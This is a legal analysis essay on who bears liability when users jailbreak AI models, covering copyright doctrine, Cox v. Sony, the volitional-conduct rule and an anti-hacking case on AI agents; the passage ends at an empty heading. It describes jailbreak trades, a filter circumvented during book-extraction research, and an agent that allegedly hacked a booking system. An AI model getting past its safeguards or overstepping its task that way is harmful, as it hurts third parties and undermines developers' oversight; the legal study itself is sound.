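# Who is liable when a user jailbreaks an AI model: secondary liability, safe harbours and the duties they create

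## What a jailbreak is and who could be held responsible

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to refuse certain requests, including requests for the full text of a copyrighted novel, a sexual picture of a real person, or help breaking into someone else's computer. The companies also filter what users type and what the model returns, and run checks on accounts. Together these measures are the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

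When a user jailbreaks a model and a third person is harmed, the user is plainly at fault, but it is much less clear whether the company that built the model is also liable. Federal AI legislation is moving slowly in the United States, as *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) notes, so people who want redress soon have to sue under existing laws. In US copyright, those laws grew out of disputes over an early film of *Ben Hur*, the home video recorder, file-sharing software and internet access, as *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) details, and they were not designed with AI in mind.

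### Jailbreaks and things that resemble them

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes jailbreaking as getting round a model's built-in safeguards with carefully worded prompts, or a whole conversational strategy, that exploit gaps in its training. The user types into the same interface as everyone else, without altering the model or needing to break into the developer's servers.

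The same harm can occur without a jailbreak, and the law may treat such cases quite differently. Often a model simply grants a harmful request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning violent attacks and asked ten chatbots about places to strike and weapons to use. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. A developer can hardly argue that a user defeated its safeguards if the model complied without the user having to bypass any.

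A user can also cause harm by accident. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Michael Goodyear imagines a student who asks Claude for a love song for his boyfriend, gets lyrics close to Taylor Swift's "Love Story" without recognising them, and posts his recording on YouTube. Goodyear distinguishes this student from users who deliberately work round a system's safeguards. AI agents can also cause accidental harm, because they act on websites and accounts as well as writing text. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent only to get him into a sold-out fitness class, but the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else.

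A user can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. A person with modest technical skill can then train the refusals out of a copy, as Ramakrishnan explains, and the developer has no way to notice or to take the model back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use, verify who a customer is and cut off access. Some developers also let customers retrain a hosted model through a paid service, which can remove safeguards too, but the developer has a chance of catching it.

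The parties to a lawsuit have a financial reason to dispute these labels. A developer will want to call the user's conduct a jailbreak, because that makes the user look devious and the safeguards look real. The victim will want to call it an ordinary request that the model should have refused. If a user rewords a question once and gets an answer, either description is arguable, and the record of the conversation may be the only evidence that can settle the dispute.

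### The people in the chain

The developer trains the model. If another company offers it to users, that company is the deployer. Microsoft, for instance, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of AI outputs into eight stages, from the creative works that become training data to the adjustments developers make before and after release. One company may train a model, another adapt it for a special purpose and another put it behind a chat window, and each company's choices affect the others' legal risks. It is usually the developer who can retrain the model, and the deployer who knows the customers and can close their accounts.

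The user supplies the prompts. Some users devise their own jailbreaks, and others get them from sellers of jailbreak tools. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one such trade, run by a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, "creators" wrote software for abusing AI services, "providers" adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels, and users made pictures with it, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The sellers also sold stolen access, using login credentials that Microsoft's customers had left exposed online. Microsoft alleges that six people built the tools and ten more used them. Sellers of such tools have a much weaker defence than a developer has, because their products are meant to get past safeguards.

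The last party is the victim, who may be a novelist, the person in a picture or the owner of a computer network. Victims may never have used the model, and they typically have no contract with anyone in the chain. They may also not be parties to the lawsuit. In the Storm-2139 case, the plaintiff was Microsoft, which sued to protect its systems, its customers and the public, and shared information about the images and the case with the victims it knew of.

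### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own unlawful act. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's unlawful act, so it can arise only if there was such an act. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that in copyright, nobody can be secondarily liable unless somebody else infringed directly. They add that direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, which is why it matters so much whether the law treats the user or the developer as the one who made the copy.

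US copyright law has several ways of getting from a user's infringement to a company:

- *Contributory liability* is secondary liability for helping or encouraging another's wrong, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026 it requires intent.
- *Material contribution* is the older theory, which appeals courts applied for over fifty years, that knowing of an infringement and substantially helping it is enough.
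- *Inducement* means actively encouraging others to infringe through specific acts, such as advertising.
- *A service tailored to infringement* is one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.
- *Vicarious liability* falls on a party that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it knew nothing about it.

Contributory liability requires intent, which a plaintiff can now prove only by showing inducement or tailoring. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes the Court on both.

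Many harms from jailbreaks don't involve copyright. For these, the victim relies on general tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a court can award damages. *Aiding and abetting* is consciously taking part in another's wrong to help it succeed. *Negligence* is injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. A product has a *defective design*, roughly, if its maker could reasonably have made it safer and did not. Negligence and defective design are forms of direct liability, because the company answers for its own carelessness or its own product, but victims also use them to make the company pay for harm that resulted from a user's actions.

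The developer has defences. A *safe harbour* is a statutory defence that protects an intermediary, often on conditions such as removing material after notice. A *superseding cause* is a later act, often another person's crime, that relieves an earlier careless party of liability.

Plaintiffs already use these theories against AI companies. Atkinson and Morrison counted the claims in 29 lawsuits against prominent generative-AI companies, and contributory infringement, vicarious infringement and negligence were among the seven that appeared at least four times. They caution that a frequent claim is not necessarily a strong one, and their account of contributory infringement predates *Cox*.

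### Why victims look past the user

A claimant who sues a user has to find that user, which can be difficult even for a large company. Microsoft noticed the theft of access behind the Storm-2139 network in July 2024 and sued ten unnamed "John Does" in December. It could name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, only in February 2025, after a court order, the seizure of a website and members of the network informing on each other. A private person who finds a fake sexual picture of herself online has no equivalent of Microsoft's digital crimes unit, and a judgment from a Virginia court may be of little use to her if the user is in Vietnam.

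Some users are hard to hold responsible even when their identity is known. *Doe v. OpenAI* is a California case about an alleged stalker with a ChatGPT account. He had faced four felony charges, but a court found him incompetent to stand trial. According to the lawsuit, he then left a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state (Poritz, 2026, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

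Claimants also have a financial reason to sue the company rather than the user. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for a thousand novels would therefore be between $750,000 and $150 million, which a large AI company could pay but few users could. Suing the company may also do more good, since a change to the model or its filters affects everybody who tries the same thing, while a judgment against a user stops only that person.

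So plaintiffs sue the company. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University describes current disputes over chatbots that allegedly gave guidance on suicide, a mass shooting at a university and a double murder. It identifies several core issues, including whether providers have a duty to spot likely misuse and users with bad motives.

A victim who cannot trace the user needs someone else to sue, but may also struggle to prove a case against the company. Krook points out that if the logs are missing, nobody can show whether the model malfunctioned on its own, followed instructions or had been jailbroken.

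### Three invented cases

In case A, a user asks a chatbot for the text of a copyrighted novel, and the model refuses. The user then gets past the refusal with a jailbreak and obtains most of the book.

In case B, a user jailbreaks an image generator and obtains a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. Microsoft alleges that the customers of Storm-2139 did much the same.

In case C, a user jailbreaks a model that is good at programming and uses its help to break into a company's network. Krook recounts a similar real case from November 2025, when Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had jailbroken Claude and used it against about thirty targets around the world, succeeding in a small number of cases.

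Suppose that in all three cases the model runs on its developer's servers, the terms of use forbid what the user did, and the developer learned of this user only afterwards. The cases still differ in how close the output is to the harm. The text in case A is itself the unlawful copy, if it is unlawful. The picture in case B can harm the person it shows as soon as it exists, and more so once the user shares it, but that person will rarely own a copyright that would let her use the copyright doctrines. The output in case C causes no harm until the user runs it against somebody's network, so the developer is one step further from the harm.

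### What safeguards prove

Both sides in these cases will want to use the developer's safeguards as evidence. The developer will say it did not intend the misuse, because it trained the model to refuse, filtered the outputs and forbade the conduct in its terms, and people do not usually go to that trouble over something they want to happen. Krook expects developers to make this argument. The internet provider Cox could point to similar measures. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that Cox banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended or terminated accounts. Where liability depends on intent, decent safeguards are a strong defence, though not necessarily a complete one.

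The victim will use the same safeguards to show what the developer foresaw. A developer that teaches a model to refuse to help with break-ins must have thought that users would ask. The developer's files may contain even better evidence. Krook mentions internal testing, audits and red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its own model to find the weak points. Repairs can also be evidence. Microsoft was right to close off the methods that Storm-2139's users had relied on and strengthen its safeguards, but having done so, it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee a similar attempt.

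Krook suggests that a developer could be negligent if it foresaw a cyberattack and put in no safeguards at all. That case is easy to decide, but it cannot involve a jailbreak, because there are no safeguards to get past. Liability is harder to decide when a developer foresaw the misuse, put in a fair number of safeguards and knew from its own tests that they would sometimes fail. Every large developer is probably in this position, given that the UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

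If courts hold that knowledge against developers, developers have a reason not to seek it. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious problem with relying on tort law alone, because the public depends heavily on developers to discover and disclose what their models can do. But if courts ignore the knowledge, a developer could give a model superficial refusal training, watch users get around it, and keep selling the model.

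## Whose act the output is: the user's or the developer's

In case A, the user ends up with most of a copyrighted novel, so someone has copied the book. The novelist's claim against the developer is direct if the developer made the copy and secondary if the user did. A court has to decide whose act it was before it can reach most of the other questions in the case, and so far there are few decisions to guide it.

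### The volitional-conduct requirement

US courts decide who made a copy by asking whose "volitional conduct" caused it. An infringer must itself cause the copying, so owning a machine that someone else uses to copy is not enough. The word "volitional" is a little misleading, because an infringer doesn't have to want to infringe, or even know that the work is under copyright.

Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), a critical history of the rule, traces it to *Netcom*, a 1995 case about an internet provider. A user had posted infringing material, and the provider's computers had copied it automatically. The judge feared that without some requirement of volition or causation, the whole internet could be liable for conduct that nobody could reasonably deter. In 2004 another court applied the rule to LoopNet, a property-listings website whose staff reviewed users'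 photographs before they appeared on the site. The court held that this screening did not make LoopNet the copier, which helps AI developers that filter their models' outputs.

The most important case for AI is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable company involved. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on machines at its own premises. It had designed the system, ran the equipment and chose which channels to offer, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button to record.

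The Supreme Court has never clearly endorsed the volition requirement. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the majority did not mention volition when it ruled against a company that streamed broadcast television. Justice Scalia defended the requirement in dissent, arguing that it only separates direct claims from secondary ones, and that a company not directly liable can still face a secondary claim. Lower courts have mostly followed Scalia.

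### The user's prompt and the model's text

Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes up what it finds, has argued the developer's side at length. The *Chicago Tribune* and *The New York Times* sued it in December 2025, partly over answers that allegedly reproduced their articles almost word for word. In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), Perplexity argues that the user was the only person who did anything between the prompt and the answer. On this view, the user pressed the button, as Cablevision's customers did. Perplexity adds that its position is stronger than Cablevision's, because Cablevision's recorder existed to make perfect copies of programmes.

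Perplexity distinguishes its service from MP3tunes, a music site that the Second Circuit found had acted volitionally, on the ground that MP3tunes's system fetched copyrighted material no user had specifically requested. If that distinction is right, the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. The user in case A asked for a particular novel, but Goodyear's student asked only for a love song and got something close to Taylor Swift's, so it is much harder to say that he chose to copy a particular work. The law professor Sean Pager likewise expects a user's liability to depend in most cases on the prompt and the intent behind it.

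In July 2026, a federal court in California accepted an argument like the developer's. Barkley & Associates, which sells study materials to nursing students, had sued the study website Quizlet over AI-generated study guides containing its content. As Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) explains, the court treated the AI as the users' tool and the users as the ones who copied. But students had uploaded Barkley's materials to Quizlet themselves, and Quizlet had not trained the models, which came from OpenAI and Google. In case A, the user uploads no such material, and nearly all the text comes from a model the defendant trained.

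The core of the argument against the developer is that the model supplies most of the output. A user who types a title and a request has supplied perhaps twenty words, and the model supplies the other hundred thousand. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting to giving an artist general instructions for a commission, because the user can't dictate exactly what comes back. National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) applies the comparison to infringement, reasoning that users with too little control over an output to own it may also have too little to be liable for it. The comparison works well for pictures. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises a case against the Chinese video generator Hailuo, in which film studios alleged that the outputs often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds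 that the prompt had not mentioned. The comparison works less well for case A, where the user knows exactly which words ought to come back, and National Law Review accepts that a prompt designed to elicit a protected work may make the user the volitional actor.

Copyhype objects to looking for a single copier. The button test picks whoever acted last and ignores everyone who designed, built and ran the system, although the rest of tort law accepts that an event can have several legally responsible causes. Copyhype would instead ask whether each party was a proximate cause of the copy, meaning a cause close enough to the result for the law to attach liability to it. The user and the developer could then both be direct infringers.

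### How much of a novel a model can supply

The argument that the model supplied the text depends on how much of a book a model can reproduce. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried to extract eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two that were not. They gave each model a short passage from a book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more, so everything beyond the opening passage came from the model.

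To score a run, the researchers lined up the output with the book and looked for passages that matched word for word. They joined matching passages that were only a few words apart, then threw out any that were still shorter than 100 words, since short matches can be coincidence. The score, which they call near-verbatim recall, is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book. It tends to be too low because it can miss text that the model produced out of order.

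The highest-scoring runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are below. The cost is what the researchers paid for the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
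| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures are not typical, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers could not start extracting one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. The scores also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, most of a first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The extraction failed, as one would expect if the models were reproducing memorised books.

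Newer models have since replaced all four, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface by the end of November 2025. A court therefore can't use the percentages to determine how much of a novel a current model would reproduce, but they show that a commercial model with safeguards could contain nearly all of one.

They also complicate the idea that a user must have bypassed a safeguard to get the text. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. In early runs, however, a filter against reciting copyrighted material cut Gemini off partway, and the researchers found a way around it. They don't count this as a jailbreak, but a lawyer defending Google might.

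If a model has memorised a novel, it may also contain a copy that no user made. Ahmed and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that a model's parameters can be a copy of the work, as a German court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. A developer can hardly blame a user for that copy, or for the copies the developer made while collecting training data. Perplexity's volition argument likewise covers only answers, and the company does not ask the court to dismiss the claims about the articles it allegedly gathered.

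### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Claimants usually find out what a model will reproduce by prompting it themselves, so they are often the first people known to have obtained the text. *The New York Times* attached examples of its articles, reproduced almost verbatim, to its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two months later, OpenAI responded in a motion to dismiss that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI said the *Times* needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, broke the terms of use and fed in parts of the articles it wanted back (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). It added that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

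The *Times* called OpenAI's hacking accusation as "irrelevant as it is false", according to Reuters' *New York Times denies OpenAI's 'hacking' claim in copyright fight* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the newspaper said it had prompted the model with only the first few words or sentences of its articles.

The two accounts can both be true. The *Times* could have typed in the first sentence of an article, as it says it did, and still have needed a great many attempts, as OpenAI says. The number of attempts matters for judging how often ordinary readers get free articles out of ChatGPT. It matters much less for judging whether the articles were in the model, since no number of attempts would extract a long passage that wasn't there.

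OpenAI did not argue that the *Times* had made the copies by typing the prompts. Its motion challenged the direct infringement claim only for copying more than three years before the suit, and the contributory claim for lack of knowledge. Perplexity notes in its own brief that OpenAI never put this volition argument to the judge. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) records that he let the contributory claim proceed in April 2025.

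The claimants' own prompts were a bigger problem in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers sued Anthropic for direct and secondary infringement because Claude allegedly reproduced their song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the secondary claims but allowed the publishers to amend them. According to MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025), the complaint described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude but did not clearly allege that any user had done it. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to concede that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in their examples. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the judge did not decide whether such prompts could count as infringement by a third party, mainly because the complaint had referred only to "users" in general. The publishers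 amended their complaint, and in October 2025 the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) let the secondary claims proceed.

There is a good argument that an investigator's prompts should not count toward secondary liability. A publisher that copies its own lyrics, or hires someone to copy them, infringes nobody's copyright, so Anthropic has nothing to be secondarily liable for. The argument for counting them is mainly practical. The developer has the records of what users typed, and until a court orders it to hand them over, a claimant has few other ways to learn what users receive.

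It seems better to treat these prompts as evidence about the model than as acts of infringement. They show what the model will do when asked, and a court can then consider how likely real users are to have asked. In the Hailuo case, samples generated by the studios' lawyers were enough, at the first stage of the lawsuit, to make it plausible that the service readily produced infringing images. How far a court should generalise from such samples is a separate question. Perplexity complains that its opponents give specific examples for only eleven registered articles, while the *Tribune* alone is suing over 3,245 registrations. It adds that the newspapers have not disclosed how many attempts those examples took.

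### AI agents and the federal hacking law

The question of who acted also comes up outside copyright. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, because the assistant was using customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order. It reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

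The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that this means a person. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The statute also covers companies, so this alone did not clear Perplexity, but the way the software worked helped its case. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, and the customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, or if the company had exercised more control over the assistant.

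The ruling is also narrow because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Still, the case clearly resembles copyright disputes. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, compares it to *Cablevision* and expects courts to look more closely at what agent providers do for their users. He suggests that the provider becomes the one who acts at some point, though nobody can yet say where that point is.

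For case C, in which a user breaks into a network with a jailbroken model's help, the ruling favours the developer as long as the user runs the attack from his own machine. It is less reassuring if the developer's agent runs in the cloud and connects to the victim's network from there. The developer's position under the hacking law might therefore depend on whose computer sent the traffic, even when the jailbreak and the damage are the same.

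### What the jailbreak changes in case A

Suppose the novelist in case A sues the developer for direct infringement over the text that the user obtained. The jailbreak helps the developer a great deal, because the user picked the book, met a refusal and kept trying until the model produced the text. It would be odd to describe the result as something the developer did and the user merely received. The developer should win under the button test. The case is closer under a test of proximate cause, because the developer trained the model that supplied the text and kept it in service. The safeguards may help even then, and Goranin explores how developers' precautions could affect the analysis in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The developer would have a weaker defence if the model had supplied the novel at the first request, as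 Gemini and Grok began to do, though it could still cite *Cablevision*.

The same facts make the user look like a direct infringer. A person who asks for a particular novel, is refused and then works round the refusal plainly intends to copy it. If the developer's records or other evidence show that this happened, the novelist can point to an actual infringement by someone else, which the *Concord* publishers could not do in March 2025. A developer that blames the user for the jailbreak therefore helps establish the first element of a secondary claim against itself. Claimants can plead both direct and secondary infringement, as the *Times* and the *Tribune* did against Perplexity, making the secondary claim "in the alternative".

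The secondary claim fails if the user's copying was lawful, however much the developer knew. If the user was the novelist's own investigator, there may have been no infringement, for the reason already given. Other users might have a defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A researcher who extracts a novel to measure memorisation, and doesn't pass it on, has a far better claim to that defence than someone who wants to avoid paying for the book.

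Before *Cox*, blaming the user was risky for a developer, because it could still be liable for materially contributing to what the user did. Contributory liability now requires intent, so the developer could defeat the direct claim by arguing that the user made the copy, and the contributory claim by pointing to its safeguards. Scalia's defence of the volition rule assumed that companies that escaped direct liability could still face secondary liability. *Copyhype* argues that courts should reconsider the limits on direct liability now that *Cox* has narrowed secondary liability. It would still protect a passive carrier like Netcom, but an AI developer is much less passive because it decides what goes into its training data. Direct infringement requires no fault, so if courts loosened those limits, a developer with excellent safeguards could be liable for a single jailbreak that got through,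 unless the courts considered the safeguards when deciding who had caused the copy.

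## Knowing about misuse: contributory liability before and after Cox v. Sony

If a court decides that the user in case A copied the novel, the developer may still be liable for contributing to the infringement. Until March 2026, its liability depended largely on what it knew. Ochoa traces the usual test, knowledge plus material contribution, to *Gershwin*, a 1971 Second Circuit decision. The test covered more conduct than inducement did, because a company could contribute to infringement without encouraging anyone to infringe.

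### General and specific knowledge

Any company with millions of users knows that some of them infringe copyright. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that such general knowledge did not make Sony liable for selling the Betamax video recorder. But Sony's involvement with a recorder ended when it was sold, whereas an online service keeps dealing with its users, so it can learn that a particular user is infringing and act.

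The Ninth Circuit based its version of the test on that difference. In 2001 it held that the file-sharing service Napster could be liable if it had reasonable knowledge of specific infringing files and failed to act. By 2007 it asked whether a company had "actual knowledge that specific infringing material is available using its system" and could have taken "simple measures" to prevent further damage. Courts in New York were less demanding. Microsoft (2026), in a brief in the OpenAI litigation, quotes an earlier file-sharing case that accepted "actual or constructive knowledge", so it was enough that the company should have known.

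Neither version fits an AI model very well. Napster could look up a song in its index and block it, but a model has no index of the novels it has memorised, and no user receives a copy until someone prompts the model in the right way. A developer that knows only that jailbreaks exist clearly has general knowledge, and one that knows a particular user extracted a particular novel clearly has specific knowledge. It is harder to classify a developer that knows a particular jailbreak will extract a particular novel but does not know whether anyone has used it. The Ninth Circuit's phrase about material being "available" seems to cover this developer, though a court could respond that no infringement occurs until a user asks for the novel.

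### How the test reached OpenAI and Anthropic

When Judge Sidney Stein let *The New York Times*'s contributory claim proceed in April 2025, he applied the less demanding New York version. The *Times* had argued that if ChatGPT's users were the direct infringers, OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to the infringement. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein relied on more than 100 pages of sample outputs and on allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. On knowledge, according to National Law Review, he also cited statements by OpenAI representatives about disagreements over copyright inside the company, and the *Times*'s notice to the defendants that their tools infringed. The defendants therefore "at a minimum had reason to investigate and uncover end-user infringement." The models' substantial lawful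 uses did not prevent the claim from proceeding.

That standard is easy to meet, and a developer could not avoid it by declining to look. In December 2025, Stein also let a contributory claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, go ahead. In the same ruling, *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) reasoned on a separate claim about missing copyright notices that if Ziff Davis could get copies of its articles out of ChatGPT, other people plausibly had too.

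The music publishers suing Anthropic in the Northern District of California needed to show more specific knowledge, and in October 2025 Judge Lee found it in their allegations about Anthropic's safeguards. The publishers alleged that Anthropic added guardrails after detecting specific cases of Claude reproducing their lyrics, then collected more such prompts and outputs to improve the guardrails. They also alleged that Anthropic received a notice whenever a request for the lyrics triggered the guardrails, and that its broader study of how people used Claude examined users' efforts to avoid the guardrails and occasions when the guardrails had failed.

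Lee held that these allegations, if true, meant that Anthropic actually knew of specific infringements by users. Anthropic denied them, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true. Anthropic had disputed only whether it knew of the infringements, so Lee did not have to decide whether Claude materially contributed to them.

Even so, the ruling showed developers how their own work on jailbreaks could be used against them under the older test. Automatic notices are probably less of a problem, since a successful jailbreak has often got past the filter that would have reported it. Developers are more likely to discover these jailbreaks by reviewing conversations afterwards, so records of those reviews would be more useful to a claimant.

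### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music copyright owners had hired MarkMonitor to detect illegal uploads and downloads and trace them to internet addresses. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers' connections.

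Cox said it sent a warning after the second notice about an account. Further notices led to temporary suspensions, and after 13 notices the subscriber could lose the service permanently. Only 32 subscribers lost it this way, while Cox cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited remarks by Cox employees who were frustrated with the notices and wanted to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

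A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement. It also found the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the vicarious claim and ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld contributory liability because Cox kept supplying internet access to customers it knew were infringing.

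On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about infringement and taking "insufficient action to prevent it" is not enough. Cox had done neither of the things that prove intent, because it had discouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

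Thomas argued that the Court had never treated knowledge alone as enough for contributory liability, citing the *Ben Hur* case of 1911, the Betamax case and *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software. He added that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that the Court was "loath to expand" such liability beyond its precedents.

Ochoa finds this reasoning poorly supported, with some justification. The earlier cases had established that inducement and tailoring were each sufficient for liability, but not that one or the other was necessary. Thomas took his description of tailoring from a concurrence in *Grokster* that had the support of only three justices. He did not discuss the decades of appeals-court decisions on specific knowledge, or the difference between a product a company sells once and a service it can stop providing.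 Ochoa does credit the majority with a clear rule that lower courts should find fairly easy to apply.

### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that inducement and tailoring were the only remaining grounds for contributory liability. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that the Betamax decision was not meant to exclude other "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law". She would have considered whether Cox was liable for aiding and abetting its subscribers' infringement, since courts applying that doctrine can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew.

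In Sotomayor's view, Cox did not know enough to be liable. A notice identified the connection used, but not whether the infringer was a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She objected, however, that under the majority's rule it wouldn't matter if Cox did know. A provider could sell a connection without risking liability even to a customer who said that a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy. She also thought the ruling left the statutory safe harbour for internet providers with no purpose.

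Her approach would have been considerably worse for AI developers. A developer often has the account, the prompts and the output in one record, so it would have much of the information that Cox lacked. It would not necessarily lose, because she also required an intent to help the infringement succeed. But its lawyers would have to argue in each case about what it knew, which the majority's rule makes unnecessary.

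### Whether an AI developer is like an internet provider

The Court described internet providers as having limited knowledge of how people use their services and no direct control over it. An AI developer that runs its own model is in a different position, because its computers process every prompt and generate every answer, and it can usually store both. It can search its own records for misuse, whereas Cox needed MarkMonitor to tell it about infringement. But processing a conversation is not the same as knowing about it, since employees don't read most conversations. If another company offers the model to users, the developer may also receive a prompt without knowing who typed it, much as Cox did not know the customers of the smaller internet providers it served.

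The difference in control is at least as large. Cox could warn a subscriber or cut off the connection, which would punish everyone in the household. A developer can refuse one request and answer the next, filter out long passages from a particular book, or retrain the model. Jailbreaks show that this control is imperfect, but Cox had no comparable control. A refusal also burdens the user far less than losing internet access, which Ochoa considers a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement.

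Cox also only carried music that its subscribers got from other people, whereas in case A the developer's own model supplies the novel. But that difference matters mainly for direct infringement.

Other parts of the comparison favour the developer. A general-purpose chatbot has about as many lawful uses as an internet connection. Cox discouraged infringement mostly by sending warnings afterwards, while a developer with working safeguards refuses the request before any copying.

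So the analogy is poor on knowledge and control, but the majority's rule depends only on lawful uses and discouragement, where the analogy is good. Thomas mentions the limits on what providers can see and control when he sets out the facts, but he does not rely on them to explain why Cox wins. He asks whether Cox induced infringement or tailored its service to it, and a company that sees everything its users do can have done neither. Ochoa similarly concludes that, under the literal rule, even knowledge of specific infringing files is not enough for liability without some affirmative step to promote infringement.

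A claimant could argue for a narrower reading of the case, in which a company that writes the infringing text is not "merely providing a service to the general public", the conduct the majority said does not create liability, and is unlike Cox, which "simply provided Internet access". A lower court might find this argument attractive, but it would have to explain away the word "only", which the majority uses both when it requires intent and when it limits the ways of proving it. AI developers do differ from Cox, but that difference seems to be a matter for the law of direct and vicarious infringement, which *Cox* did not change.

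*Cox* has also left trademark law unchanged so far. Under *Inwood*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it continues to supply its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that the Court has now rejected almost the same standard for copyright, and he expects defendants to challenge *Inwood*. For now, a developer that knows a customer is using a jailbreak to design counterfeit packaging could face a greater risk of liability than one that knows a customer is extracting copyrighted novels.

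### The claims that plaintiffs dropped

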